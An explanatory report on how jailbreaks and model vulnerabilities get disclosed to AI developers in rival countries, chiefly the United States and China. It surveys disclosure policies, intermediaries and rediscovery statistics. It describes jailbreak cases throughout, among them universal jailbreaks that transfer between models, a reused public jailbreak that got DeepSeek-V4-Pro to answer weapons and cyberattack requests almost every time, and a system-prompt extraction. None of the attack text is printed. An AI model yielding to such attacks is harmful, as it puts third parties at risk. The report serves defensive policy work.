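# Disclosing jailbreaks and model vulnerabilities to developers in rival countries

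## What is being disclosed, and to whom?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others, usually the maker first, about a weakness in a product. Security researchers developed its customs for ordinary software over several decades and are now adapting them to artificial intelligence, where the weakness is often a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and people in each country test the other's. Someone who discovers a flaw in a rival country's model, known as the finder, has information that could protect the public and could also help a competitor.

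Suppose a tester in the United States finds a jailbreak that works for many harmful requests on a model that a Chinese company runs on its own servers. The tester then tries the jailbreak on American models, and it works on two of them.

In 2025, two outsiders each reported a jailbreak to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports between finders and software makers since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), one jailbreak worked on eight companies' services and the other on seven. Both worked on services from China's DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CERT/CC notified all four of these companies on 6 March and published 50 days later. DeepSeek, the only company with a statement in the notice, classed the finding as a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level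 vulnerability" and promised to keep improving its protections. Whether that was a fair answer depends on what sort of flaw a jailbreak is.

### Models and safeguards

A model is the trained core of an AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts using huge amounts of data until the system gives useful answers. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse, such as refusal training. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes safety training, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), monitoring after the fact, and controls on who gets access. A jailbreak has to get past whichever safeguards would keep the user from getting a forbidden answer.

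A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, while a narrow one works for only a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked equally well for questions about hacking, chemical weapons and prohibited sexual content. Separately, a jailbreak transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. The tester's jailbreak is universal and also transfers, so three developers have an interest in it.

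Who can repair the flaw depends on where the model runs. If a model is hosted on its provider's servers, the provider can change its safeguards after release. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the parameters, and nobody can recall or repair the copies already taken. Many Chinese models are available both ways. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's own hosted service. The model refused every harmful request made plainly, but under three attacks that needed little skill, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain they tried. One of the three was an old jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, public on social media, which they reused unchanged. DeepSeek could still fix the flaw on its own servers, but not in the downloaded copies.

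People running those copies may not even need the jailbreak. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It noted that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. It also put GLM-5.2's overall abilities level with those of an OpenAI model only six months older.

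### Three kinds of flaw

Reports of AI flaws cover at least three kinds of problem. The first is an ordinary security bug in the software around a model, such as one that lets one customer read another's conversations. The second is a weakness in the safeguards, which a jailbreak exploits. The third is a fault in the model's everyday behaviour, such as bias against a group of job applicants, which causes harm without any attacker.

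The terms are not yet settled. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, because the standard security definition of a vulnerability left out most complaints about bias. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses "flaw" as the broadest term, and keeps "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. This report uses "model vulnerability" more narrowly than "flaw", to mean a reproducible weakness in a model or its safeguards that someone can exploit.

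Companies route the three kinds differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems, and directs model safety concerns to a separate address. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found the same split across the industry. Policies accepted vulnerabilities defined by traditional security goals 91% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucination (a model's confident false statements). Even if a security team is well run, its rules may require it to decline a jailbreak report.

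Some flaws fit more than one category. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, describes how Peking University researchers found inputs that made DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly. The cause is the model's behaviour, but a service that cannot finish its answers also has an availability problem, which is a standard security concern. Piao and colleagues describe a view that considers only the outcome, so a command that leaks private data exploits a vulnerability whether it went through a database or a language model. DeepSeek reasoned similarly in its reply to CERT/CC. The company first considered whether the model had exposed real internal information, and classified the report as a jailbreak only after deciding that the supposed secrets were hallucinations.

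### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

An engineer who receives a good report of a software bug can usually reproduce it, fix the code and check that the attack now fails. Jailbreaks, however, are statistical. Cattell and colleagues point out that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that everyone expects it to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer proves little. A report becomes useful when it describes a procedure that reliably produces bad answers.

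A jailbreak report needs to give a success rate and the number of attempts, because a jailbreak that works only occasionally is easy to miss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so *p* would be roughly 7%. A developer who tried such a jailbreak twice would see two refusals about 87% of the time and might wrongly close the case. The report also needs to name the exact version of the model, since a hosted model can change before the developer checks it.

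The other common measure is how much effort a jailbreak takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could break every system it tested, but that the time needed on some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Such progress makes attacks take more effort but does not rule them out. In April 2026, according to CNAS, the institute needed less than six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

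A jailbreak's severity also depends on what the model behind the safeguards can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that unlocked nothing more would not matter. CERT/CC called the two jailbreaks of 2025 low-severity on their own, but the same weakness would deserve a higher rating in a model that can plan a cyberattack.

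There may be no complete repair. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples when to refuse, and that the boundary it learns is always an approximation with gaps. *Securing AI*, an earlier paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that repairs to machine-learning systems tend to be partial and to reduce performance, which is still true. Its claim that attacks on such systems were brittle and often failed has held up poorly, given that an unmodified public jailbreak succeeded every time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

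### From software disclosure to AI disclosure

The argument over publishing security weaknesses is older than computers. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* begins with an 1853 treatise on locks, whose author argued that discussing bad locks openly led to better ones. In computing, the issue became urgent in 1988, when the Morris worm infected several thousand machines. Some researchers traded details on closed mailing lists, while others thought vendors ignored any flaw that was not public. Under a policy circulated in 2000, someone who found a flaw could publish it if the vendor did not reply within five working days. In 2002, a mailing list named Full Disclosure opened for people who wanted all details published immediately.

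Most of the industry settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, a name Microsoft adopted in 2010. The finder tells the developer privately, allows a limited time for repair, and then publishes. During that time, called the embargo, those who know of the flaw do not publish it. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as reducing the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being repaired. The deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair exists. Google (2015) chose 90 days, reasoning that skilled attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product.

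In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky faced a problem much like the tester's when he found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. The flaw affected many vendors. Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters, and the vendors prepared repairs in secret and released them together on 8 July. The details leaked soon afterwards. Competitors can evidently cooperate on a shared flaw, but each additional party told about it could leak the details.

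AI has since made embargoes harder to sustain. Anthropic, which now finds flaws in other organisations' software, aims to publish the most serious ones after 30 days and the rest after 45, or sooner if a repair appears. On a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), open-source maintainers went further and argued that embargoes have begun to harm security, because if one person's AI system can find a bug, another person's probably will too. Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone else independently finds a flaw that is still secret. The maintainers were discussing software bugs, and whether jailbreaks are as easy to rediscover is a separate empirical question.

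Efforts to apply coordinated disclosure to models began with developers' need to warn one another, the subject of an early proposal, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. Cattell and colleagues then designed a fuller scheme. Each developer would publish a document stating what its system is for and which known faults it does not intend to fix, an independent panel would settle disputes between finders and developers, and software would automatically check that a reported fault exists and stays repaired. The panel was the boldest part, because often only the developer of a hosted model can verify a complaint about it.

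Paperwork also makes disclosure harder. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, that only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and that recipients did not pass reports on by default. A finder whose jailbreak works on several models must therefore tell each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, that produces one standard report the finder can send to several developers and coordinators at once.

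### The finder's options

Householder and colleagues describe disclosure as a process in which participants keep asking "Who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. A tester has six main options.

| Option | In the opening case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer | The Chinese company alone learns of the jailbreak | The two American models stay exposed |
| Tell every affected developer | All three companies learn of it | Three sets of rules, and more people who could leak it |
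| Tell one's own government | A US agency such as CAISI receives it | The agency may not pass it on |
| Use an intermediary | CERT/CC contacts all three companies | The tester gives up some control over timing |
| Publish | Users, rivals and attackers learn of it together | Attackers can use it until each company responds |
| Retain | Nobody else learns of it | All three models stay exposed, and someone else may find it |

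Retention means not telling the developer about a flaw, either to use it oneself or to deny the developer the benefit of knowing about it. Governments have long retained zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, because intelligence agencies can use them to break into computers. Some governments have an equities process, a procedure for deciding whether to disclose such a flaw or retain it. A tester who reports a flaw to a government agency may no longer be the one who decides whether the developer is told.

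The courses can be combined. Coordinated disclosure, for example, is private notice followed by publication, and an intermediary can manage both steps. Householder and colleagues recommend using an intermediary when a case involves several vendors, when the parties are in dispute, or when the finder lacks experience or time. But some first steps rule out later ones. A bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, often requires a confidentiality agreement. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes terms from Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for the most dangerous weapons risks that do not clearly permit a finder to report the same jailbreak to a second company. A tester who went to an American bounty first might have no clear right to warn the Chinese developer.

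### Who finds flaws

An academic generally wants to publish and receive credit, so a long embargo is a problem and a permanent one is worse. An independent evaluator needs the trust of developers, who grant early access to their models, and also a public reputation for candour. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test, balances the two by telling the developer about flaws it can repair and sharing the others with the wider community. Both parts of this rule apply to a model that is hosted and open-weight, because the developer can repair the hosted version but not the copies people have already downloaded.

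Companies find flaws in each other's products, and their reports can have unintended commercial effects. According to CNAS, US officials heard in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and several other firms had jailbroken Fable 5. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it from the public altogether.

Government agencies have the most mixed motives. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tests domestic models and has a fairly plain interest in seeing them repaired. Agencies also test foreign models. CAISI and the UK institute jointly examined China's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent work on cyberattack tools. A government can use such a finding to warn customers away. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST, its parent agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard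 Lutnick as saying that the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An official who wants to make that case gains more from a flaw being public than from its repair.

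## Can a jailbreak be reported to a foreign developer, and does the report lead to a repair?

Foreigners have reported ordinary security bugs to Chinese AI companies, and the companies fixed them. There is much less evidence that reporting a jailbreak leads to a repair. One person who reported a jailbreak to DeepSeek said the company had repaired it, and DeepSeek answered another report without confirming a specific repair. Several leading American developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes regardless of who finds them, so being foreign is often not the first obstacle.

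### What AI companies accept

The broadest evidence comes from a study of 264 vendors by Piao and colleagues. They took the companies from nine lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy on reporting flaws in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, on the main bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address, for 96 companies (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

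Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks. Three accepted them and eight excluded them, so the 27% acceptance rate is based on very few cases. Nearly all the other companies had no stated position, and someone who found a jailbreak would have to guess whether they would accept a report. Such a company may still repair a flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI provisions in its policy but repaired a flaw that let attackers run code through its AI agent. Unlike most jailbreaks, however, that flaw broke an ordinary security rule.

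Companies gave Piao and colleagues fairly consistent reasons for excluding AI flaws. Seven regarded the behaviour as expected, eight wanted clearer evidence of impact, and five objected that such flaws could not be reproduced reliably. Google also stated in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reason makes sense for most software bugs, where the user is the potential victim, but much less sense for a jailbreak that unlocks help with a weapon, because the user is then the attacker and the victims are other people.

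The sample included DeepSeek and Huawei. Piao and colleagues put Huawei among 115 "silent" vendors, which had not updated their policies to address AI. Intel, Samsung and Zoom were in the same group, so the silence was not limited to Chinese companies. The study followed policies only up to August 2025, and some developers have opened new reporting channels since then.

### Where American developers take reports

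Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the main American developers in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for jailbreaks.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The bounty requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement; the cyber programme is open to anyone but unpaid |
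| OpenAI | A bounty for the same weapons risks | Requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No place to describe the jailbreak itself, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address for model issues | Outside the company's bounty |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |

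Having an address for reports does not guarantee a response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling anyone, but without a substantive reply, a finder cannot know whether to wait, try again or warn others.

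Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that legal risk may explain some of this silence. If a developer documents a danger and someone is later harmed, the record could help the victim prove negligence. This risk gives companies a motive to leave reports unanswered, but it does not show that SpaceXAI had that motive.

Personal contacts help when reporting a jailbreak. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, has contacts that a stranger in another country lacks, because it tests models for several developers before release and knows people at others. Even so, developers dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

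Anthropic's cyber programme is the most useful example of how to handle a jailbreak that affects developers in more than one country. Anthropic set it up after the US government intervened over Fable 5. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to any other affected developer. An American tester could therefore tell both Anthropic and an affected Chinese company without breaking the programme's terms. The programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of one model, so the tester would need another way to report a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons.

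### Where Chinese developers take reports

Tencent, which makes the Yuanbao assistant, publishes detailed rules for vulnerability reports in Chinese and English. In the Chinese rules, *TSRC 漏洞处理和评分标准* (2025), Tencent undertakes to confirm receipt within one working day and generally aims to fix critical and high-risk problems within 24 hours. However, it does not accept jailbreaks "for now". Its list of reports that earn nothing includes content risks that do not come from a security flaw, such as getting a model to make improper statements, and other problems in a model's prompts and responses.

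Until May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy had almost the same exclusion as Tencent's rules. It ruled out "content issues with model prompts and responses" (Anthropic, 2026), but it gave a separate address for reporting jailbreaks and asked for enough detail to reproduce them. Tencent's rules contain no such alternative.

A foreign finder could easily miss Tencent's exclusion because the list of excluded problems in its English rules, *Bounty Policy* (2025), does not mention model responses. In those rules, Tencent welcomes finders from abroad, explains how to open test accounts and names Yuanbao as a core asset. Someone who read only the English version might spend days documenting a jailbreak that the Chinese rules require reviewers to decline.

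Tencent also controls when a finder may publish. Under the English policy, a finder must wait until the company has closed the report, fixed the flaw and given written permission. The terms set no deadline, so a slow repair could delay publication indefinitely. A finder who wants to keep the right to publish should settle that before submitting the report. A Chinese company that receives a report may also have duties to the state.

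It is less clear what DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai accept. A company with no obvious policy page may still accept reports, since Piao and colleagues found 21 vendors that had no formal process but gave a dedicated contact. DeepSeek has also replied to foreign finders.

### Reaching a developer through an intermediary

Someone who finds a jailbreak but has no contact at the developer can ask CERT/CC to report it. The centre notifies each developer and records the date and any reply. In the 2025 case, CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. It notified Meta 12 days later, and X, whose Grok model was also affected, on 8 April, 17 days before publication. CERT/CC treated DeepSeek much like the others and gave it more time than two of the American companies.

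The centre cannot make a company respond. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also sponsors its notices, which could make a Chinese company wary. DeepSeek, the only developer with a statement on record, replied anyway after 21 days.

FLARE-AI, a reporting tool built by Longpre and colleagues, reduces the work of reporting a flaw to several developers. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not forward reports of such material, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Instead, it directs the finder to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions determine which fields appear next. Six fields are required, and a finder can fill in up to 30.

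The finder then names the affected models, and the tool suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases to notify. It sends the report to those the finder chooses, either directly into their systems or to their official email addresses. The tool stores nothing by default, and the finder can also download the finished report and deliver it personally.

FLARE-AI may work less well for reports to Chinese developers. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe, and none of the seven AI developers among those organisations was Chinese. The tool can email a report to a Chinese developer, but that developer had no part in deciding what the report should contain. Sending the report to CERT/CC as well would at least give the finder a coordinator who can follow up.

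### What happened to reports that crossed the border

The clearest successes involve ordinary security bugs. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing users' chat histories and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed public access. Tencent fixed a flaw in its image generator HunyuanDiT that could let an attacker take over a user's machine, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Tencent HunyuanDiT merge Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). The Zero Day Initiative is a programme based outside China that buys reports of flaws from the people who find them and passes the reports to vendors.

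In both cases the company could see exactly what was wrong and had an obvious interest in fixing it. An open database exposes the developer's own secrets, while a jailbreak mainly endangers third parties. The cases show that messages from abroad reach Chinese companies and that the companies act on some of them, but they are weak evidence of how those companies treat jailbreaks.

The best evidence of a jailbreak repair comes from early 2025. Wallarm, an American security company, used a jailbreak to make DeepSeek's assistant reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. SC Media covered the case. Wallarm has said that DeepSeek addressed the problem, but its account is not backed by published success rates from before and after the fix. The jailbreak also exposed something DeepSeek wanted to keep private, which gave the company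 a reason to act that most jailbreaks would not.

The CERT/CC case ended less clearly. DeepSeek's reply mentioned no change aimed at either jailbreak. The CERT/CC notice says the first jailbreak worked on DeepSeek, but the company's own entry reads "Not Affected", probably because DeepSeek believed no real internal information had leaked. A company can evidently close a report by classifying it this way, without repairing anything.

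The record for American developers in that case is no better. The notice says that various vendors changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it does not name them. A few months earlier, the finder of the first jailbreak had reported a different one to OpenAI through the same centre. Cullen, who wrote both notices, recorded that OpenAI had mitigated it. By March the same finder had another jailbreak that worked on ChatGPT, so the earlier repair had not blocked every attack.

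This record probably makes developers look more responsive than they are, because finders like to publish once a flaw is fixed and have less reason to write up a report that nobody answered. Barton-Cooper's account of the SpaceXAI email is an exception. Some developers may also repair jailbreaks quietly, which would make them look less responsive than they are, but outsiders cannot count those repairs.

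### Chinese finders and American models

Chinese researchers regularly report flaws in software that Americans use. Tencent Zhuque Lab lists several flaws it disclosed in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, including a high-severity one in the Bluetooth code. Linux's maintainers take reports from anyone, but flaws in hosted American models are harder to report.

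Access is the first difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so a researcher there may break the terms of use just by opening an account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that usage policies also forbid trying to elicit harmful answers, and that a developer's promise not to sue good-faith researchers may not cover jailbreaks if its security programme excludes them.

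It can also be unclear whether a finder is eligible to report. The disclosure policy that Anthropic closed in May 2026 barred anyone on a sanctions list and anyone who lived in a country "sanctioned by the United States Government". The United States has sanctioned many Chinese companies and officials but has not placed the whole country under an embargo, so the clause could be read as excluding everyone in China or only people on the lists. A careful finder in Beijing would have wanted written confirmation of eligibility before relying on the policy's legal protection.

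Such restrictions are common. Piao and colleagues found that 38% of the policies that mentioned AI, and 28% of the others, limited who may take part, often by nationality or because of export controls. Tencent has a narrower restriction, which denies rewards to people it cannot pay because of sanctions. On paper, an American has clearer permission to look for security bugs in Yuanbao than a researcher in China had for Claude under Anthropic's old policy.

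### What a repair can and cannot change

The developer of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak by training a classifier to recognise the attack, retraining the model to refuse, or watching for accounts that use the attack and closing them. A change on the server protects every user of that service at once, whereas Tencent's fix for HunyuanDiT helps only those who install it.

Developers and finders disagree about how hard it is to fix a jailbreak. Google told finders that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, because blocking a known attack is much easier than making a model resist every future one. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reported that jailbreaks other developers had long since blocked still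 worked on DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. A finder's report can mostly lead to repairs like those developers made, which stop known attacks but don't solve jailbreaking.

A repair does not change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a new version that refuses more reliably, but anyone who wants harmful answers can keep the old one. Someone who downloads only the parameters also does not get any protections that surround the hosted version. DeepSeek has described R1 as "relatively unsafe" without external risk controls, according to tech360.tv, a news site summarising a *South China Morning Post* story.

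A report about an open-weight model can still help if it reaches the people who run or use the model. Many companies run copies of Chinese models for their customers and can add their own filters. CSET argued that disclosures about machine learning flaws should inform users and security managers as well as vendors, because vendors often cannot fix the flaws. This advice is right for open-weight models, since a repair on DeepSeek's servers would not protect a hospital or bank that gets the same model from another host.

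### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A jailbreak can keep working after it becomes public. In FAR.AI's May 2026 test, Struppek and colleagues reused a public jailbreak dating from DeepSeek-V3.2, and it still succeeded every time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It took about 15 minutes of effort. Their other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

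These jailbreaks left the model with nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding. That makes their high success rates more serious, because some jailbreaks damage a model's reasoning so badly that its answers are of little use.

Struppek and colleagues concluded that the known vulnerability remained "completely unpatched". The result shows that posting the jailbreak on social media had not been enough to stop it. In February 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported equally complete success against R1. After fifteen months of bad publicity, DeepSeek still had not produced a model that could resist simple attacks.

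The test is much weaker evidence of what a private report would have done. Nobody is known to have sent DeepSeek this jailbreak directly, and the published account of the test does not mention a private report. DeepSeek may never have noticed the post. It may also have noticed the post and decided that a fix was not worthwhile, or tried to fix the problem and failed. It could also have blocked the attack on V3.2 and then lost the repair when it trained a new model. Private reporting would help a great deal if DeepSeek had missed the post, but very little if it had decided against a fix.

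FAR.AI shares flaws with the wider community when a developer has left them unpatched or when nobody can patch them. It published success rates, the effort involved and a broad description of each attack on V4-Pro, which was enough to warn companies that use the model. The most effective of the three attacks was already public, so a private report about it would have given DeepSeek a chance to repair its hosted service without giving attackers anything new.

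A finder could test the value of private reporting with fairly little effort by measuring how often a jailbreak works on the hosted model, reporting it privately, waiting for an agreed period and then repeating the same requests. If a jailbreak that used to work every time now failed in all 60 independent attempts, the finder could be about 95% confident that its success rate had fallen below 5%. The finder would also need to try close variants, since a developer can block the exact wording in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. Repeating the test on the developer's next model would show whether the repair had lasted.

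## Would the flaw stay secret, and does it exist in other models too?

Keeping a flaw from a rival is worthwhile only while nobody else has it. Once a criminal or another government finds the same flaw, staying silent no longer keeps it from attackers and only prevents the developer from protecting users. Software flaws have often stayed secret for years, though AI is probably shortening that time. Testers can find jailbreaks within hours, and some jailbreaks work on both American and Chinese models. Someone who hides a jailbreak from a Chinese company may therefore be leaving American models vulnerable too.

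### How long software flaws stay secret

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, used data from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public.

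Ablon and Bogart treated the collection as a stockpile whose owner discards publicly disclosed exploits once a year. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76% of the stockpile. The figure was 0.87% when the owner discarded exploits every 90 days and about 40% over the whole 14 years, so a rediscovery rate means little without a time period. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. They found no statistically significant predictors of a long life among features such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was public, but their sample was small.

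In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often two different parties reported the same flaw. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

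People still quote a higher figure of 15% to 20% a year, which comes from the original version of the paper. The Hill reported it at the time in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explained the mistake. Google's automatic testing system had filed many of the Chrome duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. Herr and Schneier checked the Chrome records by hand, and the revised paper of October 2017 gives the lower figure.

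### Why the two studies differ

The studies sampled different flaws. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws from people who wanted working attack tools, while Herr and colleagues studied serious flaws that people had reported to the software's makers. Many bounty hunters search the same browsers and phones, often with the same automatic tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups may look for different flaws and use different methods, such as manual analysis.

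The studies also counted different events. In the RAND data, an outsider had to make the flaw public, while Herr and colleagues counted any second report, including one from the maker's own staff. But they could usually see a second report only if it arrived before the repair, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after it is fixed. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The 12.7% is therefore not strictly an annual rate, and it might have been higher if every flaw had stayed unrepaired for a year. The records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

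Neither method can detect a rival agency that finds a flaw and keeps quiet. Clary (2017) pointed out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of government stockpiles worry most about this case. The true overlap between two countries' agencies could be lower than RAND's figure if they search different software. Clary also noted that a rival can steal a secret flaw without rediscovering it, a risk RAND's figures don't include.

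### What the rates imply over several years

If others find a constant fraction *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Yearly rate | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years | Time until half are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart, yearly stockpile) | 94% | 75% | 11.8 years |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 87% | 51% | 5.1 years |
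| 20% (top of the withdrawn range) | 80% | 33% | 3.1 years |

The 75% figure is too high even for RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart followed the 127 exploits with usable dates and estimated that a quarter became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years. A yearly rate of 12.7% would produce almost exactly the second result. Under the constant risk they assumed, their average life of 6.9 years implies a similar yearly loss of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%. The 5.76% is lower partly because it is a median, which gives little weight to unusually bad years. The stockpile also seems to have included exploits whose status they could not establish. The two studies therefore agree much more closely than their main figures suggest, and a finder planning to keep a software flaw secret for five years should have expected roughly even odds of success.

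If people find the easy flaws first, those that survive the early years will last longer than the formula predicts. The chance of at least one rediscovery also rises with the number of flaws kept secret. Someone holding ten flaws, each with an independent 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year, has a 44% chance that at least one will be rediscovered in that time.

### AI and the supply of software flaws

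Both studies describe a period when skilled people using automatic testing tools did most of the searching. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives other organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws.

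Anthropic also publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |

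The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number with no known repair tripled to almost 4,500. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review, so some of the reported flaws may be false alarms.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge these numbers. Anthropic does publish the details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, used them to compare severity ratings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. The number of reported flaws is large,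 but a good part of them are less dangerous than Claude's ratings imply.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In at least one other case, according to VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, a firm called AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Other people are evidently finding some of the same flaws, but these cases don't show how often, because it is unclear how many findings Garrity could have checked for overlap. The "duplicate" label in Anthropic's records doesn't help, because it marks two of the company's own findings that turned out to be the same bug, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

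AI will probably make rediscovery more common because it lets each searcher find more of the existing flaws. Suppose a product contains 1,000 flaws and a second searcher finds 50 of them at random. Any particular secret flaw has a 5% chance of being among them. If AI lets that searcher find 500, the chance rises to 50%. Real searches are not random, and two people who run similar models over the same code will probably find more of the same flaws than this example suggests. The chance of rediscovery would stay low only if the product had far more flaws than searchers could find.

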